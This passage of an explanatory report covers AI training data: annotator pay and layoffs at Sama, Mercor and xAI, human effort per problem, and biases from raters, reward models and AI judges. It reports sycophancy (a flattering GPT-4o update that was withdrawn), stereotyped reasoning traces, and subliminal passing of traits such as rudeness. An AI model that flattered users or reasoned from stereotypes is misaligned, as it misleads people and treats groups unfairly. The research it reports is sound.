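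The board explicitly applies the third criterion to AI models and synthetic data. A model fails it if someone can prompt the model with a few known details and obtain new, meaningful information about a particular person. Revealing that a person's record was in a dataset can be enough to fail. In one of the board's examples, a supposedly anonymous dataset reveals that Alex's record was among those of a rowing club, and therefore that Alex is a member.

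One can check whether an inference depends on a person's data by regenerating the dataset without that person's record and seeing whether the inference still works. Differential privacy limits in advance how much including the record can change the result, although a loose limit (a large ε) may still leave a significant risk.

According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the board also recommends that companies consider synthetic data for training AI models. This is consistent with the draft, since synthetic text can reduce the use of personal data even when it is not anonymous. The board advises organisations to reassess anonymity periodically as technology improves. Zhang and Mireshghallah's results suggest that developers should also reassess it after every round of training, even when the new data contains nothing personal.

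## What happens to the human work

Collecting fewer human ratings may leave annotators with less paid work. The newer methods mainly aim to replace human work in ranking a model's answers, writing demonstrations for the model to copy, and labelling harmful text so that software can recognise it.

Lambert estimates that human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more per prompt, while an AI judge costs less than a cent. At those prices, ranking outputs for InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would cost at least $33,000 using people and under $330 using an AI judge.

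### Labelling abuse in Kenya

The harm to workers is clearest in the labelling of abusive text. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, describes a project that OpenAI gave to the outsourcing firm Sama in November 2021. About three dozen workers in Kenya read and labelled passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, some extremely graphic. OpenAI used the labels to build a detector for such text, and the detector later became part of ChatGPT.

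The workers and Sama gave different accounts of the conditions:

| | Workers' accounts and documents | Sama's account |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32–$2 | $1.46–$3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150–250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

A worker who reads 250 passages a shift has just over two minutes for each, while one who reads 70 has nearly eight. Some passages were more than 1,000 words long. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. All four workers whom Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read.

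### Low pay and sudden cuts

Annotation work can also be insecure when the material is harmless. Mercor, which recruits people to produce training data, had about 5,000 people labelling data for Meta at the peak of a project called Musen. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that Mercor ended their work on it and offered them a very similar project at $16 an hour instead of $21. The offer promised steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours, but a labeller would need to work 52.5 hours at the new rate to earn what 40 hours had paid before. One contractor said, "You don't just dump thousands of people," according to Forbes, as quoted in VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*.

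Surveys suggest that many data workers in the United States are poor. Futurism cites 2025 research by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, in which 22% said they had experienced homelessness. It also cites a study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman, in which about 86% had struggled to pay their bills. Workers who are struggling financially may be more likely to answer a union's survey, so these percentages may not apply to the whole workforce.

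In Kenya, 184 former Facebook moderators are suing over their treatment. They reviewed posts for Sama, a job that involved material similar to what chatbot trainers handle. They allege that Meta and Sama made them redundant in retaliation for a petition about working conditions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that they could sue Meta in Kenya. Tech-ish reports that the employment court postponed another ruling in February 2026, about three years after Sama stopped moderating for Meta.

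### Layoffs and their causes

Many annotators have lost their jobs, but it is hard to show that automatic training methods were responsible. In April 2026 Sama sent redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi after Meta ended an annotation contract. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that Sama tried to keep the contract and failed. About two months before Meta ended it, Sama workers had complained of having to watch private footage from users' smart glasses, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends* highlights how heavily Kenya's outsourcing firms depend on a few foreign clients. Losing one client can put more than a thousand people out of work, whether or not their work is automated.

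Elon Musk's xAI made a more deliberate change in September 2025. It laid off at least 500 annotators, mostly generalists, and said it would make its specialist team ten times larger, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators*. The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs* says the company cut a third of its annotation team and made staff take skills tests just beforehand. But xAI had added about 700 annotators since February, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025), so the team was probably still larger than at the start of the year.

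Specialist jobs aren't secure either. *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports that xAI paused hiring for its specialist team less than a year later. In December 2026, Scale AI, one of the firms that found contractors for InstructGPT, cut dozens of jobs from the team that helps leading AI companies refine their models. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) links Scale's troubles to Meta's purchase of nearly half the company in 2025, after which several of Meta's competitors paused their business with Scale. Scale cut about 14% of its workforce a month after that deal. Faisal adds that the largest AI companies now do more of their data work themselves, so some of the lost jobs may have moved to Scale's former customers.

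### Paying experts to define good work

There is no objective test for a good financial analysis or advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

The feature follows Katya, a writer who lost her job because of ChatGPT and found work through Mercor. She joined several hundred people writing questions that users might ask a chatbot. They wrote an ideal answer to each question, then a long list of criteria for what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training. She liked the work and the pay, but the project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later.

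Her situation seems common. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Futurism (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Mercor hires job-seekers to train models in the kind of work the job-seekers used to do.

Pay for training AI varies enormously:

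| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Labelling abusive text for OpenAI, 2021–22 | $1.32–$2 after tax |
| Mercor's replacement for Musen | $16 |
| Tutoring xAI's models, 2025 | $45–$100 |
| Civil rights law, 2026 | up to $400 |
| Advice from startup executives and investors, 2025 | up to $1,000 |

The rate for lawyers comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and the rate for executives comes from Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. Both rates are advertised maximums, so they do not show how many people earn them or for how many hours.

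Most figures for the size of this market come from the firms that sell the labour. Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026, according to its co-chief executive Brendan Foody (Riley 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*). An entry for the Online Journalism Awards estimates that AI companies spend $10 billion a year on data and workers. The entry mentions only Mercor as the supplier, but the estimate presumably covers the whole industry, since it is five times Mercor's reported revenue.

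Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, writes that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network "getting paid" to train models. But Mercor has said that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, which is 0.6% of five million. Bloomberg has reported that Mercor pays contractors more than $1.5 million a day and, in another report, more than $2 million a day. If these numbers describe roughly the same period, the average person working in a given week earned about $350 to $470. At $45 an hour, that is eight to ten hours of work. Earnings also vary widely. In one example from EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026), a radiologist earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

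### The hours behind one coding problem

Following a single problem through training shows where human time goes. Suppose the problem is to write a program that takes a list of meeting times and returns the smallest number of rooms needed. The model writes 64 answers to it over the course of training. Developers rarely publish how long such work takes, so the table assumes that a person needs:

- an hour to write the problem
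- two hours to write a correct solution and tests
- half an hour to write a rubric
- five minutes to grade an answer

When an AI judges the answers, a person also grades two answers to check the judge. When the model writes the problems, a person spends 20 minutes inspecting one of every 20 problems.

| Minutes of human work | People grade every answer | A program runs tests | An AI judge uses a rubric | The model writes the problem and a program checks the answers |
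|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the problem | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Writing a solution and tests | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing a rubric | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Grading answers | 320 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking the system's work | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| **Total** | **380** | **180** | **100** | **1** |

Using a program to grade answers cuts the total human time by about half, but the remaining three hours all require someone who can write problems and tests. Writing tests for a question takes as long as grading 24 answers, so it saves time only if the model answers that question more than 24 times. R1-Zero wrote about 26 answers per question on average, so on these assumptions, writing new tests for every question would have saved almost no human time. DeepSeek avoided most of that work by reusing exam and contest problems.

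RLHF can take less human time per problem than automatic checking, because a reward model scores most of the answers. InstructGPT's contractors ranked at most nine answers per prompt. At five minutes per answer, that would take 45 minutes, compared with two hours for writing the tests. But tests score code more reliably than a reward model does.

The AI judge needs fewer human hours than the tests, but it is more likely to accept a wrong program. Having the model write the problems, as in Absolute Zero, removes almost all the human work on individual problems, but people still have to build the system. If building it takes 300 hours, that adds 18 minutes per problem for 1,000 problems, but only 11 seconds per problem for 100,000. This saving is available only when the system can get correct answers without a person.

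Realistic practice in office work takes much more preparation. In 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. An agent can make thousands of attempts without anyone watching, but developers first have to reproduce the software and decide what counts as finishing the job.

### Less work, different workers or better conditions

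Mercor's revenue doesn't show whether total human work has grown. A million dollars pays for 62,500 hours at $16 an hour, but only 2,500 at $400, so spending could rise quickly while the number of hours fell. A count of hours across the industry would show whether it has, but the companies mostly publicise revenue, network sizes and hourly rates.

There is better evidence that the work is moving to different people. When xAI dismissed generalists and advertised for specialists in medicine and finance, the new jobs were of little use to anyone without those qualifications. An annotator in Nairobi who loses a job can't replace it with one for an American lawyer, even if total pay for the work rises.

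Higher pay doesn't guarantee better conditions either. Katya had to install monitoring software before she could start, and her project ended without warning. Moneywise reports that Mercor's contractors have complained of intrusive surveillance and of being "treated like cattle". Some also accuse the company of misclassifying workers as independent contractors, who are supposed to decide for themselves when and how they work. Lawyers and doctors may find it easier to leave such a job than people who need it to pay rent.

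### Sparing people harm and taking away their income

The case for automation is strongest for abusive text. A detector trained on tens of thousands of labelled passages can screen any number of new ones without a person reading them. In Constitutional AI, a model made all the comparisons of harmfulness used in training. Far fewer people have to read such material all day, but some are still exposed to it. People have to check whether the software still detects abuse, and crowdworkers wrote many of the harmful requests used in Constitutional AI.

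Workers who are spared this content can lose income, as happened when Sama ended its work for OpenAI. Sama cancelled the contracts in February 2022, eight months early, after OpenAI had also asked it to collect violent and sexual images, some of them illegal. Sama's managers told the workers that Sama didn't want to expose them to such content again. "For us, it was a way to provide for our families," one worker recalled replying. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid projects, and the others lost their jobs.

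Junior labellers had earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of around $70 for handling explicit material. Losing the bonus alone cut their income by 29%. Sama made the decision for reasons unrelated to automation, but a detector that took over the same work would have had the same effect on their pay.

A developer that automates such work could use some of the savings to compensate the people who did it. Paying 36 people $240 a month for the eight months left on Sama's contracts would have cost about $69,000. That is roughly a third of the $200,000 the contracts were originally worth, and it does not include treatment for anyone the work had already harmed.

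## Which biases remain and which are new

When programs or models replace annotators, the annotators' opinions no longer shape training directly. Whether that makes a model less biased depends on what "bias" means, because a method can reduce one kind of bias and make another worse. Labels can be wrong in a consistent direction, as when raters give higher marks to answers that flatter the user. A model can treat groups of people unequally, for example by assuming that a nurse is a woman. Its answers can also cover only a narrow range of values and styles, so that everyone who asks for a wedding speech gets a similar one.

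### What human raters contribute

Raters tend to reward agreement with the user. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's preference data that found people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering.

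According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), among equally correct answers, annotators favour those that a base model is more likely to produce, and this bias persists as developers collect more preferences. Hiring more annotators doesn't correct an error they all make, so a model trained on these preferences learns to give conventional answers.

Reward models can also treat groups unequally. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models preferred text that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but preferred text that confirmed stereotypes about gender and profession. These opposite tendencies cancel out when averaged, so a biased reward model can look neutral.

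A small pool of raters also leaves out many people's values. Even if OpenAI had picked InstructGPT's 40 contractors at random from the population, a group that makes up 1% of it would have had a 67% chance of not being represented.

### Whose problems and whose numbers

A program that checks arithmetic doesn't reward views about gender or religion, but people can still introduce bias when they choose the problems and the accepted formats. For example, all the questions in R1's reinforcement learning were in Chinese or English, according to *DeepSeek-R1*.

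Even a numerical check can favour one country's conventions. In Greek, "1.500" means one thousand five hundred, but a program written for English reads it as one and a half. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that a checker rejected five of six correct answers that used the Greek thousands format. Training on those scores would teach the model to stop writing numbers the Greek way.

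The same paper cites evidence that GRPO can shift a model's reasoning back towards its dominant language. In one small model, rewarding only accuracy reduced language consistency to zero, and adding a language reward like R1's fixed this. A Greek speaker may still get the right answer when the reasoning is in another language, but can't check it if they don't read that language.

### Stereotypes after reasoning training

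The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) tests whether models rely on stereotypes. A question might mention an older and a younger person and ask which of them is bad with phones. In the ambiguous version, the text lacks the information needed to answer, so the correct answer is "unknown". The unambiguous version adds that information.

Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, compared three instruction-tuned models with models of similar size that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For ambiguous questions, their bias score is

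| stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers | / all answers

If a model answers 100 ambiguous questions with 84 "unknowns", 11 stereotyped answers and 5 that go against the stereotype, its accuracy is 84% and its bias score is 6%. For unambiguous questions, the bias score is the gap in accuracy between questions whose true answer fits the stereotype and those whose true answer contradicts it.

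| Model | Accuracy, ambiguous (%) | Bias, ambiguous (%) | Accuracy, unambiguous (%) | Bias, unambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, instruction-tuned | 92.9 | 3.4 | 83.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 7B, reasoning | 84.3 | 6.6 | 86.2 | 5.9 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 80.0 | 7.1 | 87.7 | 5.4 |
| Llama 8B, reasoning | 78.9 | 7.9 | 90.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen 32B, instruction-tuned | 98.7 | 1.0 | 89.7 | 3.7 |
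| Qwen 32B, reasoning | 91.7 | 5.2 | 95.4 | 1.2 |

The reasoning models were better at finding an answer in the text, but worse at recognising that the text didn't contain one. Annotators examined 300 reasoning traces and found that 85% repeated a stereotype as a justification and 74% brought in details that weren't in the question. Switching off the reasoning lowered average accuracy on the bias tests by more than 10 points. Asking the model to check its reasoning for these two faults reduced bias.

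The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the paired models also differ in their training data. DeepSeek found almost no change in social bias in its own tests. DeepSeek-V3 scored 96.7% on BBQ and R1 96.6%. On DeepSeek's in-house safety questions, 20.3% of V3's answers about discrimination were unsafe, compared with 19.7% of R1's, although the share across all topics rose from 17.6% to 25.2%. R1's training included a safety reward model, so these results don't show what training on maths and code alone would do.

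### The values of an AI judge

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has low bias, while AI preference data has little noise but high bias. If five raters each choose the better answer 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. Asking one AI judge five times won't correct a consistent bias against informal English. The rule understates human bias, though, because raters share a preference for conventional answers and for answers that agree with them.

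Most direct comparisons of AI and human feedback have not measured social bias. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that in the RLAIF study, AI feedback matched human feedback on summarisation and helpful dialogue and did better on harmlessness. A model can do well on all three and still treat groups unequally.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of where a judge's values come from. The researchers had ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used lists of words that psychologists associate with individual achievement, such as "success", or with relationships, such as "friends". Llama-based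 models ranked the achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked the relationship words higher.

In an earlier test, one developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma. The Llama version gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variations of "Love". Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models before any preference training. When they trained their own reward models from both families on identical data, the difference persisted. The choice of base model therefore partly determines a judge's values.

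Cultural preferences can pass from a judge to a model in the same way. *Jury Duty* (2026) warns that they are hard to notice because they are hidden inside a score. *JuICE* (2026) cites research in which judges often defaulted to middling scores in languages with little training data. If a judge gives every Amharic answer 3 out of 5, for example, training on those scores can't teach the model to write better Amharic answers. However, *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that learning to write down local criteria before choosing improved a judge's performance by more than 10% on average.

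### Votes among similar models

Training on a single model's majority votes pushes out minority opinions. Adding other models to the vote helps little if they share mistakes, as AI judges often do. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote included weaker models, which would have lowered its accuracy even if their mistakes had been unrelated.

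*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the similarity of errors in forecasts of 568 events by three models. The average correlation was 0.77, whereas correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

(1 + 2r) / 3

At r = 0.77 this is 0.85, so consulting all three removes only 15% of the variance, compared with 53% at r = 0.2. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve, so better models may not solve the problem.

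### Are models' answers becoming more alike?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between the model's answers was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced an identical motto for a social media page.

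Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request have to share a topic. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8 for similarity. The pairs in Jiang's data passed that threshold two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. When 15 newer models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Neither study collected human answers, and people may also favor that comparison. Changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

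Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared models from five families released between 2024 and 2026, using 25 measures of content, wording and layout. Over that period, each model's own answers became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Different models grew further apart on 14 of 21, although the overall meaning of their answers became more similar. A person who always uses one chatbot may therefore see less variety.

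Some of the sameness in model output comes from post-training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After such training, for 40% to 79% of the questions in one test, all the answers meant the same thing. Other researchers found that one open model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a character called Elias came from 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Training on synthetic text could spread such habits to later models. Rare material is also most at risk from model collapse, and *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that collapse may affect marginalised communities and languages with little data earlier and more severely.

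### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can acquire a teacher's preference from text that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
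3. Software discards any reply containing anything except numbers and separators.
4. A student trains on the numbers without seeing the prompt about cats.
5. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes chooses cats much more often than before. Cloud's team found that this worked when teacher and student shared a base model, and their theory explains why. Suppose the student starts with the original parameters and the teacher's parameters differ from them by Δ. In the simplest case, where a model's output is a weighted sum of its parameters with weights x, one step of training on the teacher's output changes the student's parameters by η(Δ·x)x, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and Δ is

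η(Δ·x)²

which is never negative. Imitating the numbers therefore tends to move the student towards the teacher's parameters as a whole, including whatever makes the teacher favour cats. If the student starts from different parameters, the numbers may pull it in an unrelated direction.

Later experiments suggest that a shared starting model makes the effect much stronger but isn't essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without that preference:

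| What teacher and student share (Pythia models) | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial parameters, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not initial parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The strength of the effect also depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters, and it mostly disappeared when the test prompt differed from the training prompt. Tang and colleagues saw it when they trained all the parameters of a small model, so the effect doesn't always require LoRA.

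A judge can pass on a preference through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had student models write lists of numbers or invented words. The judge, a copy of the student's base model that had been given a favourite animal, scored the lists, and the students trained on those scores with GRPO. The preference reached the student in 17 of 48 variants of the experiment. The effect was small, typically changing the relative probability of two animals' names by a few per cent, and the researchers didn't detect it when the judge came from another model family. They also found that a judge's preference for undesirable traits, such as rudeness, could reach the student's answers.

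These results matter most for methods in which a model learns from copies or earlier versions of itself, because the effect is strongest there. Filtering out suspicious words wouldn't stop the effect. Using a judge from another model family should help, but the student may then learn that family's values from the scores.

### Who writes the principles

Anthropic's staff wrote the principles for the first version of Constitutional AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) asked members of the public instead. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and location. The participants proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. The researchers removed duplicate and unsuitable proposals, which left 275.

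Software divided the participants into two groups with different voting patterns and gave each statement a score:

score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Suppose 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree with a statement. If the first group is twice as large, 77% of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.38. The researchers kept statements that scored at least about 0.72, so strong opposition from the smaller group could block a popular statement. But a minority spread across both groups would not have this protection, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

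About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public version placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The team trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model trained on the public constitution was less biased on all nine of BBQ's social dimensions, and the improvement was comparatively large on disability. Scores on language and maths tests were nearly identical, and raters found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. However, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of American political opinion, across the whole political spectrum. The researchers think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often.

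The result shows that public input can work, but it doesn't show that this constitution represents the public. The study excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, and the team couldn't balance the sample by race with the recruiting company's tools. Researchers wrote the first 21 statements, decided which proposals were relevant, and merged and reworded the winning ones. They also didn't directly measure whether the model followed its principles.

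### Reducing bias with synthetic data

The public constitution is also an example of synthetic data reducing bias, since the principles reached the model through AI revisions and comparisons.

Developers can also generate data to correct a particular bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) lists synthetic data among the remedies for excessive agreement with users. For example, a program could pair the same factual question with opposite user opinions and keep the correct answer fixed, so that agreeing with the user would no longer earn a reward. This is harder for questions of taste or politics, where someone has to decide when agreement is appropriate.

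Fine-tuning a model for one purpose can also change its biases. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) tested its fine-tuned model on BBQ's ambiguous questions. When the model didn't answer "unknown", it went against the stereotype 57% of the time, compared with 18% for OpenAI's o1. But this measure doesn't count how often a model wrongly picks a person instead of answering "unknown". A model that makes this mistake on 2 of 100 questions, following the stereotype both times, scores 0%, while one that makes it on 50 and follows the stereotype in half of them scores 50%.
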